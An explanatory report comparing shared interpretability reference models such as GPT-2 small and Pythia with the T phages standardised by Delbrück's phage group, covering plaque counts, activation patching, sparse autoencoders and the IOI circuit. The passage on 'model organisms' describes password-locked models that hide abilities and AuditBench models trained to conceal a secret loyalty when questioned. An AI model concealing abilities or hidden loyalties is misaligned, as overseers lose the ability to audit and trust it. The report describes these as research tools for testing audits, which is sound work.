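# Shared reference models in interpretability research, compared with the standard T phages

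## Why researchers share specimens, and the terms needed to follow the comparison

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it computes its answers. A reference model is a trained network that many groups study so that they can compare results. Much of the interpretability work on language models concerns a few freely available objects: GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019; the Pythia suite, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI; the very small TinyStories models; and released sets of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts. Biologists have shared specimens for much longer. In 1944, for example, a circle of researchers agreed to concentrate on the T phages, seven viruses that infect the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

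Both fields started with the same problem. When two groups used different methods on different specimens and got different results, nobody could tell whether the methods or the specimens were responsible.

According to *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* (Subedi and Barr, 2021), data before the T phages came from a random collection of viruses and bacterial hosts, and comparison between laboratories was unsystematic. The paper's own measurements suggest how much the choice of host can matter. Subedi and Barr used the same procedure to grow the phage T4 on two strains of *E. coli*. An infected cell released about 190 new viruses in strain B and 109 in strain K-12. Two careful laboratories using different strains would therefore have disagreed by a factor of 1.7 about how many viruses T4 produces per cell.

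In interpretability, results can vary with both the specimen, here a model, and the method. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that most studies of a model's internal mechanisms look at a single model, and that a behaviour found in one model may be missing from another with slightly different training data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in the example inputs or search settings lead to very different accounts of which parts of a network perform a task. If two groups work on the same weights (the numbers that training fixes in a network), they can at least rule out the model as the source of a disagreement.

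### Phages and plaques

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria and cannot multiply without them. A T4 particle attaches to molecules on the surface of an *E. coli* cell and injects its DNA, and the cell starts making new phages instead of its own parts. The cell then bursts, a process called lysis, and the new particles spread to other cells. The time between infection and bursting is the latent period, and the average number of phages released per cell is the burst size. For T4, Subedi and Barr measured a latent period of about 20 minutes. The number of free phages then rose for about 10 minutes, as one cell after another burst, and levelled off.

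The surface molecules that a phage attaches to, called receptors, vary between bacterial strains. On K-12, T4 can use a protein called OmpC as well as lipopolysaccharide, a compound of fat and sugar in the outer membrane. Strain B has lost OmpC, so T4 can use only lipopolysaccharide there. The result of a phage experiment therefore depends on both the phage and the host strain, the strain on which the experimenter grew and counted the phage, and it means little unless the report names that strain.

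Phages are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, so researchers count them by the damage they do. The experimenter spreads a little very dilute phage on nutrient jelly, along with enough bacteria that the colonies merge into a cloudy film called a bacterial lawn. Where a phage lands, it infects a cell, which bursts and releases offspring that infect the neighbouring cells. After some hours, this leaves a clear spot in the lawn, called a plaque.

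*From plaques to pocks* (Sankaran, 2026) describes how Félix d'Herelle, the microbiologist who reported and named the bacteriophages in 1917, diluted a burst culture roughly a millionfold into fresh dysentery bacteria and spread a drop on jelly. The bacteria formed a coat with bare circles, called plaques, about a millimetre across. D'Herelle concluded almost at once that each plaque was a colony of the phage, much as a dot on a plate is a colony of bacteria. Counting plaques therefore gives an estimate of the number of phages in the stock. If a tenth of a millilitre of a millionfold dilution gives 50 plaques, the dilution holds 500 phages per millilitre and the original stock held 500 million per millilitre.

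(Strictly, the figure counts plaque-forming units, because a defective particle, or one that cannot infect the lawn in question, leaves no mark.)

D'Herelle's sampling had a weakness because he drew successive drops from one tube, which assumes that the phages are evenly spread through it and multiply in sync. In the late 1920s the Australian researcher Macfarlane Burnet divided the mixture among many capillary tubes of equal volume and plated ten of them at a time, at fixed intervals over several hours. His counts rose in steps, each marking a new round of bursting cells. Sankaran reports that a different phage on a different bacterium gave the same sequence. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes the phage researcher Gunther Stent, who wrote in 1963 that the plaque assay had probably done more than any other single factor to make the field's growth possible.

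How much the host matters depends on what the experimenter measures. In Subedi and Barr's tests, T4 gave almost the same plaque count on K-12 as on B, even though the burst sizes were very different. Among eleven other strains, T4 could burst all three standard laboratory strains but only three of the eight that cause disease.

### A language model as a specimen

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) uses "model instance" to mean a particular model, identified by its architecture, initial parameters and training data.

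A model's architecture specifies what kinds of component it has, how many there are, and how they connect. Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. The training data is the text from which the model learns to predict. The initial parameters are the values of the model's weights before training. They are random, and a computer generates them from a number called the random seed, which commonly also determines the order of the training text. Training then adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the model's predictions.

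Training produces a file of weights, and this file is the specimen. Together with the architecture, it fully determines what the network computes, so everyone who downloads it has the same network.

Training a model with the same recipe but a different random seed produces a different model. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs with new seeds to the Pythia suite, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Models that differ only in seed may behave much alike while their parts are arranged differently. Trott points out that the numbering of components within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect component 1 of layer 3 to have the same function in two models, even when they share an architecture and a training set.

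### Heads, patching and circuits in one sentence

Give a trained model the words "The capital of France is" and it will assign a high probability to "Paris". The text enters as a list of numbers for each token. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

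h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the lists as they arrive, Attn for all the layer's attention heads, and MLP for a block that transforms each token's list separately. Because each component adds its output to the lists, a researcher can treat the final state as a sum and examine what each component contributed. The numbers in h are the model's activity, or activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

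The model makes its prediction from the list at the last token, "is". Nothing in that word concerns France. An attention head is the component that moves information from earlier words to later ones. At each token it computes a set of shares, adding up to one, over that token and the ones before it, and brings in information in those proportions. At "is", some head may give most of its share to "France". (May, because this particular head is an illustration. Finding the real one takes an experiment.)

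The usual experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the output of one head. They then run the model on "The capital of France is", replacing that head's output with the saved one and changing nothing else. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. If the answer barely changes, the head probably doesn't carry such information, at least not by itself. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use this pair of sentences in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and point out that the test can't detect what the two have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Ablation is a variant that deletes a component's output instead of swapping it. Another variant, path patching, changes what one component passes to one other component while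 the rest of the network receives the original.

After enough such tests, a researcher may be able to diagram the components that matter for a task and the connections between them. This is a circuit, a small part of the network's computational graph that carries out a particular task. For the capital of France, it might consist of a head that brings "France" to the end of the sentence and an MLP block that maps the country to its capital. A much-studied real circuit, in GPT-2 small, picks the right one of two names to finish a sentence.

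Early in training, the same model would have continued "The capital of France is" with nearly random text. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. A researcher can repeat one measurement at every checkpoint to find out when a component began to perform its function.

Trott did this for about the simplest job a head can have, which is looking at the token immediately before. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of a head is

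R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n−1)

where A(i,j) is the share of attention that the head gives, at token i, to token j. A score of 1 would mean that the head looks at nothing else. Trott computed it for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, at 16 checkpoints, on sentences from ten English stories. Heads with high scores tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text, whatever the seed or size. Where in the network they sat was considerably less consistent. The study measured attention patterns only. Trott notes that these are necessary but not sufficient for establishing what a head is for.

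### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and layers are parts of a model's architecture, and they need not match the concepts the model works with. A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is possible because only a few concepts are active at any moment.

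A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo that mixing. It is a small second network, trained on the activity of the first. Let x be the model's activity at one token and one place in the network, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers. The SAE first encodes x as a much longer list f(x), in which almost every entry is zero:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE then rebuilds an approximation of x, written x̂, from a dictionary of directions d₁ to dₘ:

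x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i is active. W, b, c and the directions are all numbers that training sets, and in the standard version training makes this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)]

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. Designers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but a count changes in whole-number jumps, which give training no slope to follow. They usually fix the length of each direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by shrinking every f and stretching every d. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f(x).

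When the constant λ is high, only a handful of latents are active on any token, which makes them easier to inspect, but the rebuilt activity is a less accurate copy. Lowering λ improves the copy but makes the list of active latents longer and harder to interpret.

Researchers can judge the copy by putting x̂ back into the model in place of x and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

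Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share. One latent might be active on the names of European countries, another on closing brackets. These labels are hypotheses and can be wrong, whether a person or another model proposes them. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to produce a layer's output from the layer's input, while an SAE learns to reproduce the activity it is given.

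Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also involves a random seed. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with different random starting points can learn different latents, so anyone who reports a finding about a latent needs to specify both the model's weights and the SAE's.

### Two meanings of "model organism"

In biology, a model organism is a species that a community studies in depth to learn about other species. The term spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and in 2000 the US National Institutes of Health made it official with a list that included the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and budding yeast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) distinguishes these from experimental organisms, a wider class that includes every organism biologists experiment on. In an influential account by Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, a model organism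 has a broad representational scope (the range of species to which results might extend) and a clear representational target (the phenomena it stands in for). Philosophers disagree about what justifies extending results from a model organism to other species.

Breeders also standardise these organisms by removing most of the natural variation from laboratory strains. This makes the effects of an intervention more reliable and allows a second laboratory to repeat and extend the work of the first using nearly identical animals.

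Some interpretability researchers use the term in this sense. Sharkey and colleagues ask what the fruit fly of their field should be. They want it to be open, cheap to use, and representative of many other systems, with public training data, a repeatable training process, and several versions trained from different seeds. They note that researchers had mostly worked with networks that meet only some of these criteria, such as GPT-2. "Reference model" is the plainer name for such a fruit fly network.

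In AI safety, "model organism" more often means a model that somebody has deliberately given a flaw. Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) sorts these by purpose. Worst-case model organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique. A password-locked model, for instance, conceals an ability unless the prompt contains the password, and the tester tries to bring the ability out without it. Natural model organisms show how a flaw could arise in a realistic training process, as when training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour far outside that set. Ward calls them natural because the training is realistic, not because someone came across the model in that condition. For constructed model organisms, researchers train directly for the property they want to study, such as a hidden goal, using any method that works, including ones that no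 developer would use on a product.

In this report, a "planted-behaviour model" is one deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour, a kind that needs its own name in the comparison with the T phages. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes how developers made AuditBench, a suite of models with covert traits such as a secret loyalty. They fine-tuned an existing model on invented documents, then trained it further to disclose its trait less often when questioned. The developers know which trait each model has, so they can check whether an auditing method finds it, whereas nobody has a comparable record of what a method should find in GPT-2 small.

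## The seven T phages and their common host

In 1940 Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, took a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biological research. At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy who was working on phages in New York, and in 1943 he invited Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist from St. Louis, to visit. According to *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), a chapter of a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, these three formed the nucleus of the phage group.

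The existing literature on phages was confused. Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who worked with the group, remembered Delbrück's early papers as "a little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports". Inconsistent names were part of the problem. In the 1930s Vladimir Sertić, who worked at d'Herelle's private institute in Paris, published a classification meant to standardize them. According to the biographical article *Vladimir Sertić*, researchers still use many of his names, such as φX174. But consistent names are of limited help when every laboratory studies a different virus.

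Until 1944, most workers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made it almost impossible to build up comparable knowledge, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Delbrück therefore negotiated what became known as the phage treaty. Its parties agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, all of which infect *E. coli* strain B.

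The treaty partly consisted of other people agreeing to adopt material that its promoters already had. Perry (2005), in *Thomas Foxen Anderson*, identifies T1 and T2 as the phages that Anderson, Luria and Delbrück had photographed in 1942 under the names α and γ. Luria was still using the Greek letters, and already using strain B, in *Mutations of Bacterial Viruses* (1945).

### What the treaty fixed, and what held it together

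Besides the phages and the host, the treaty called for standard growth conditions. Anderson discovered by accident how much these mattered. He wanted to irradiate infected bacteria with ultraviolet light, which ordinary nutrient broth absorbs, so he switched to a simple transparent medium. According to Perry, T2 then gave its normal plaque count, but the counts for T4 and T6 were very low. T4 and T6 couldn't attach to their host without a helper molecule such as the amino acid tryptophan, which broth contains but the simple medium lacked. Later work showed that the helper frees the phage's long tail fibres, whose tips grip the bacterium.

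*Viruses 1950* (1950), Delbrück's conference proceedings, gathers much of what the field then knew and ends with a syllabus by nine members of the phage group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to the syllabus, at low concentrations the rate at which tryptophan activates T4 varies with about the fifth power of the concentration, so halving the tryptophan would slow activation about 32-fold. T5 is stable in broth, but in a dilute solution of table salt at 20°C about 78% of it becomes inactive within an hour. Two laboratories with the same phage and the same bacterium could therefore get very different counts if they used different liquids.

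The treaty left researchers free to choose their questions and methods. The Caltech syllabus covers antibodies, radiation damage, chemical composition, genetic crosses and electron microscopy, all on the same few phages. Researchers disagreed about which of these approaches deserved the most attention. Seymour Cohen, a biochemist, complained that the syllabus undervalued the biochemical work. Its writers rejected the criticism, but Delbrück's foreword recommended Cohen's review as a complementary account.

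Researchers could still make new mutants, and the group developed a notation for them. T2h is a mutant of T2 with a changed host range, and T2r is one that bursts its hosts faster and leaves larger plaques with a clear edge. Mutant bacteria got similar names. B/2 is a version of strain B that resists T2, and B/3,4,7 resists T3, T4 and T7. A reader in another city could tell from the label which material to ask for.

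The phage group was an informal network, and no organisation could punish anyone who ignored the treaty. Training probably did the most to hold the group together. In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, which ran every year for 26 years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test that included multiplying and dividing large numbers. Well over 400 students attended in total, including established physicists such as Leo Szilard. Of the about 130 who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück also started a series of phage meetings. Eight people attended the first, in 1947. From 1950 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor, with hundreds of participants over time.

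A student who had spent a summer learning to count T phages on strain B had an obvious reason to continue at home, because the techniques worked and other people could check the results. Researchers still use these phages with strain B. *Rapid Evolution of Ionic Silver Resistance in Escherichia Phage T7* describes a recent experiment with T7 on strain B, which is now available from a culture collection as ATCC 11303.

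### Seven phages, four groups

The T phages were a fairly varied panel. They shared the ability to burst strain B, but a shared host is weak evidence that phages are closely related. According to the Caltech syllabus, T3 and T4 infect a very similar range of bacteria but are unrelated by every other measure.

A better test of relatedness used antibodies. If an experimenter injects an animal with one phage, the animal's blood serum will afterwards inactivate that phage and, more weakly, its relatives. This test divides the seven into four groups, and members of a group also look alike. The table combines the groups and the electron microscope measurements in Delbrück's volume with genome sizes from Subedi and Barr. (A nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre.)

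| Phage | Group by antibody test | Appearance reported in 1950 | Genome, thousands of base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | alone | round head, 45–50 nm; slender tail, 150 nm | 48 |
| T2 | with T4 and T6 | elongated head, 65 × 80 nm; straight tail, 120 nm | 164 |
| T4 | with T2 and T6 | indistinguishable from T2 | 169 |
| T6 | with T2 and T4 | indistinguishable from T2 | 169 |
| T3 | with T7 | round head, 45 nm; no tail seen | 38 |
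| T7 | with T3 | round head, 51 nm; no tail seen | 40 |
| T5 | alone | round head, 100 nm; distinct tail | 121 |

(T7 does have a tail. *Comparative evaluation of long-term preservation methods for morphologically distinct bacteriophages* lists it as short, with fibres, and some microscopists had already reported tails on T3 and T7 by 1950.)

T2, T4 and T6, known as the T-even phages, are close relatives. The numbering was arbitrary, so it is a coincidence that they all have even numbers. Their tails contract, and their DNA contains a modified base in place of cytosine. Subedi and Barr found that the three phages' DNA sequences are more than 96% similar. The odd-numbered phages have little in common apart from ordinary DNA and tails that don't contract. For example, T5's genome is three times as long as T3's.

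This variety protected the group from some mistakes. Soaking T2, T4 or T6 in strong brine and then suddenly diluting it empties their heads and leaves only shells, but does nothing to T1, T3 or T7. Ultraviolet light inactivates all seven, but at low doses the survival curves of T2, T4, T5 and T6 bend in the opposite direction from those of T1, T3 and T7. Someone who had worked only on T2 could easily have assumed that either result held for all phages. The T-even phages were not interchangeable in every experiment either, since T4 and T6 needed tryptophan in Anderson's medium and T2 did not.

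### Crossing viruses

Because the set included both related and unrelated phages, it also allowed a new kind of experiment, in which two phages infect the same cell. When the two are unrelated, such as T1 and T2, each bacterium releases only one of them. With T2 and T4, which are related, most bacteria release both, and in 1946 Delbrück and W. T. Bailey found something unexpected among the offspring.

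They infected bacteria with ordinary T2 and the r mutant of T4. Some of the new phages were like one parent or the other. Others were T2 with the r character or T4 without it, so the two viruses had exchanged hereditary material inside the cell. The resistant bacteria made it possible to sort the offspring. Only the T4 types form plaques on a lawn of B/2, and only the T2 types do on a lawn of B/4. The plaque's appearance shows whether a phage carries r.

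Hershey and Raquel Rotman then crossed many different mutants of T2. Recombinants appeared at definite frequencies, which depended on the characters involved. In his essay for Delbrück's volume, Luria took this to mean that a phage contains separate genetic units, probably a hundred or more. The argument depends on adding up frequencies from many crosses, and it would have been very hard to make if each cross had used a different virus on a different host.

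Shared phages also let researchers check the plaque count itself. Plaques measure infective units, but they don't show how many physical particles go into each one. Luria and Robley Williams mixed phage with a known number of tiny plastic spheres and counted both under the electron microscope. They found twice as many particles as infective units for T2, 20% fewer for T4 and 30% more for T6. Because the two counts agreed within a factor of two, the syllabus treated the plaque count as an absolute concentration.

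### The fluctuation test and the luck of strain B

The best-known experiment on this material came a year before the treaty. When a phage attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the cells burst, but hours or days later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the phage. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück asked whether contact with the phage made a few cells resistant, or whether a few cells had already mutated and the phage merely killed the rest. These explanations were hard to tell apart because the only way to find a resistant cell was to expose it to the phage.

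Luria's solution was to compare many small cultures, each started from a few sensitive cells. He wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back the mathematics. If each of N bacteria has a small probability p of becoming resistant on contact with the phage, the number of resistant cells in a culture has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of about Np. Separate cultures should then differ no more than repeated samples from a single culture.

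If the mutations happen during growth, their timing matters, because a mutant passes its resistance on to its descendants. A mutant that appears two doublings before the end leaves four resistant cells, while one that appears nine doublings before the end leaves 512. Most cultures should then contain few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture a great many.

Greenspan and Kukan (2024) summarise the results in *Historical Highlight*. In three experiments with ten samples from one large culture, the variances in the number of resistant cells were 15, 27 and 3.8. In sets of separate small cultures, the variances ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. The separate cultures most often had no resistant cells, but a few had hundreds. The mutations had therefore happened before the cells were exposed to the phage.

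Greenspan and Kukan point out that the choice of bacterium may have helped Luria and Delbrück. About half of all bacteria are thought to have a defence called CRISPR-Cas, which stores fragments of DNA from invading phages and uses them to recognise and cut matching DNA later. A cell that acquires such a fragment becomes resistant because it met the phage, and it passes the resistance on. This is close to the hypothesis Luria and Delbrück rejected. Strain B has no working CRISPR-Cas system, presumably by chance. If it had had one that worked against T1, resistance would have come from both mutation and contact with the phage, and the results should have been harder to interpret. Resistant cells would also have differed in whether the phage could still attach to them, whereas in strain B attachment was consistently lost.

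This argument rests on what biologists now know about CRISPR-Cas; Greenspan and Kukan did not repeat the test on another strain. The more often cells acquire resistance through CRISPR-Cas relative to how often they mutate, the less clear the results would have been. Still, the conclusion was true of strain B and T1, and nobody in 1943 could have known which features of strain B it depended on. Luria and Delbrück were careful not to generalize, writing of their finding, "It remains to be seen whether or not this is the general rule."

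### From T2 to T4

The treaty named seven phages, but researchers did not study them all equally, and their favourite changed. In the early years it was T2. Hershey and Martha Chase used T2 in their 1952 experiment on whether genes are made of DNA. The review *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management* credits that experiment with settling the question. Petrov, Ratnayaka and colleagues (2010), in *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*, note that T2, T4 and T6 were close enough for people to discuss them as one biological entity.

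Petrov and colleagues attribute the later move to T4 largely to two projects. In the mid-1950s Seymour Benzer, a physicist who had joined Delbrück's group at Caltech, began studying two neighbouring T4 genes, rIIA and rIIB. By crossing large numbers of mutants, he showed that the sites of mutation within a gene lie in a line. In 1961 Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues in Cambridge used mutants of rIIB to show that cells read the genetic code in groups of three letters. Benzer had already mapped that gene, which was a strong reason to prefer T4 to an equally good phage without a map.

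The other project produced a collection of mutants. A phage with a broken essential gene can't reproduce, so a laboratory can't ordinarily grow a stock of it. In the early 1960s, Richard Epstein, Robert Edgar and their colleagues solved this problem with conditional lethal mutants, which grow under one condition but not another. Temperature-sensitive mutants grow at a lower temperature but not at a higher one. Amber mutants grow only on certain bacteria, which can compensate for the defect. An experimenter can grow a stock under the permissive condition, switch to the other condition, and see at which step reproduction stops.

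Epstein and Edgar shared the mutants freely. Work on the collection, together with comparisons between T4 and its relatives, eventually led to detailed accounts of how T4 copies its DNA, switches on its genes and assembles its particles. The mutants also helped make T4 a model organism in the biologists' sense, and not just a shared specimen. Researchers concentrated on T4 this second time without a treaty, because the tools that now existed for it made it easier to work on.

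T4 became the reference for a large family of phages, though it resembles most of them only in part. By 2010 researchers had sequenced about 40 of its relatives, and only 31 to 33 genes, about 12% of T4's genome, were common to all of them. Most of the archived relatives had come from plating sewage or faeces on the same laboratory strains of *E. coli* used for T4. In the summer of 1964, for example, an undergraduate named Rosina Berry isolated about 60 phages from sewage plants on Long Island with strain B as the host, so her collection could include only phages that grew on that strain.

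The treaty set had a well-known gap because all seven phages are lytic. They reproduce by promptly bursting the cell. Many other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium, which goes on dividing and passes the virus to its descendants. This is called lysogeny, and work on T1 to T7 could not have revealed it. The phage group knew about it from other phages and, in the best-studied case, another species of bacterium. The Caltech syllabus even described lysogenic bacteria as apparently the main reservoir of phages in nature. In *Genetic Studies of Lysogenicity in Escherichia coli*, Lederberg and Lederberg (1953) observed that recent research on *E. coli* phages had worked out the biology of viruses that lyse their hosts promptly, and turned to the more enduring relationship between virus and host.

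### How far the stocks have drifted

A phage stock, unlike a file of weights, can change each time a laboratory grows more of it. By 1950 several versions of ordinary T2 were already in use, and authors had to write T2H or T2L to say which one they meant. Subedi and Barr set out to measure how far the T phages had changed over a longer period.

Subedi and Barr obtained a box of sealed glass ampoules that Robert Hancock and coworkers at the University of Adelaide had prepared in 1972. Each held 10 millilitres of phage with some chloroform, at a labelled concentration of 1 to 5 billion plaque-forming units per millilitre, and the box had been kept in a cold room at about 4°C. T5 was missing, and they left T1 sealed because it has a history of persisting in laboratories and contaminating stocks of *E. coli*. They opened at least three ampoules of each of the other five phages.

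T2 and T4 had barely survived, with averages of 3.3 and 3.7 plaque-forming units per millilitre, or roughly one phage in a billion. T6 had survived much better, at about 140,000 per millilitre. T3 and T7 gave no plaques, and growing the contents of whole ampoules overnight with fresh bacteria recovered no phages. Subedi and Barr suggest that the T-even phages may keep better than the odd-numbered ones. One box with an incomplete storage history is weak evidence for this, and they ask for evidence from other collections.

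A few surviving phages were enough to regrow the stocks and sequence their DNA. Subedi and Barr compared the 1972 T4 stock with two modern ones. One came from their own laboratory, which had acquired it in 2016 from a group that had bought it from a culture collection. The other came from Venigalla Rao's laboratory in Washington, which had received it before 1990 from August Doermann, one of Delbrück's early recruits. The first differed from the 1972 stock at 8 places in a genome of about 169,000 base pairs, and the second at 13. Several differences were in essential genes, including those for the tail and for enzymes that handle DNA.

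Subedi and Barr interpret these as drift between separately maintained stocks. The timing of the drift is somewhat uncertain, because Rao's stock has all 8 differences found in the other modern stock, plus 5 of its own. The 8 shared differences may have arisen in a common ancestor of the modern stocks, or in the line that led to the Adelaide ampoules. Only the extra 5 are clear evidence of changes in one laboratory's line.

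Comparison with the standard T4 sequence in the public database gave a much larger figure. The 1972 stock differed from it in 172 places, and the two modern stocks in 172 and 175. If drift were responsible, three stocks with different histories would have had to move away from the database sequence by almost the same amount while staying very close to one another. Subedi and Barr think it more likely that the database entry contains errors. Researchers had assembled it from small cloned fragments with older methods, and last updated it in 2003. The entries for T2 and T6 date from 2018 and used modern sequencing, and the 1972 stocks of those phages differed from them in only 12 and 16 places. Subedi and Barr proposed the 1972 phage as the new reference sequence for T4. (It is also possible that the old entry accurately describes a T4 stock that had itself diverged, though the contrast with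 T2 and T6 makes errors the better guess.)

None of the differences between the three T4 stocks had a measurable effect. The ratio of plaque counts on K-12 and strain B did not differ significantly between stocks. Latent periods, burst sizes and the rate at which the phages killed a growing culture over 16 hours matched on each host. All three stocks burst the same strains in the host-range test. One mutation in Rao's stock affects the tail-fibre protein that recognises the bacterium, so it might have changed the host range, but it lies at position 417 of 1,026, well away from the final stretch of about 140 positions that earlier work had linked to host range.

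These tests used rich broth under ordinary conditions, so they could have missed a difference like the one Anderson found when he changed the medium. But the T4 stocks remained interchangeable after 48 years for the routine measurements that most laboratories make.

Stocks of other T phages may have been less consistent. Subedi and Barr cite a 1979 study by William Studier, which found that T3 and T7 stocks from different sources varied widely and that some laboratories were working with different strains altogether.

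## GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

Researchers chose GPT-2 small independently, without an agreement like the phage treaty, and at first for practical reasons. The weights were free, and the model was small enough to run on an ordinary computer but good enough at English to be worth explaining. For *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 prompts through it on a MacBook and recorded the activations they needed in about ten minutes.

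Researchers used TransformerLens, a free library that names the intermediate results inside a transformer so they can read or overwrite any of them with a few lines of code. In the tutorial *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda, who created the library, went through the best-known study of GPT-2 small with three of its authors. He called its result maybe the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery* teaches from the same study. Newcomers therefore learned the methods on GPT-2 small, much as students at Cold Spring Harbor learned to count plaques on strain B.

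The accumulated results eventually became a reason to use the model, as Benzer's map was a reason to use T4. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) lists published accounts of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects and chooses a later year to complete a range of dates, and of how some of its heads continue sequences such as the days of the week. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduces an automatic method for finding circuits, uses GPT-2 because it is "a classical model typically studied from a circuit's perspective".

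### One sentence through the circuit

The study that Nanda discussed explains how the model completes sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and give the other. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100, along with common places and objects.

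The model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each possible next token. The researchers' main measure was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

In their account, heads in the early layers detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where. Heads in the middle layers carry this information to the last word, "to". There it shifts the attention of a few late heads from "John" to "Mary", and they copy "Mary" to the output.

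Wang and colleagues found these steps in reverse order, starting at the output and working back with path patching. For the replacement activity, they ran the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes any reason to prefer one name. For each head in turn, they replaced what it sent directly to the output at the last word. Only a few heads had a large effect. Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.)

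These three heads give "Mary" an average attention share of 0.59 at the token "to". To test whether the heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers took the model's internal representation of a name and passed it through the part of each head that determines its output. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three name mover heads.

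The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head divides its attention by comparing a query, computed at the current token, with a key computed at each earlier token. It then brings over a third quantity, the value, from the tokens that match best. The researchers patched only the routes from other heads into the name movers' queries, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When they patched all four at once, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these the S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, "John".

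At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". They could pass on either the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate these signals, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. In some, the two names had swapped positions, and in others, the name signal indicated Mary or someone unrelated. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

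| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum comes close to all six numbers:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name. With both signals reversed, the model's output favors "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

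The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from information already written at the second "John". Wang and colleagues patched the routes into these heads' values and found four more heads that mattered. Two of these, heads 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. They also attend to earlier copies of the current token in strings of random tokens, so the researchers called them duplicate token heads.

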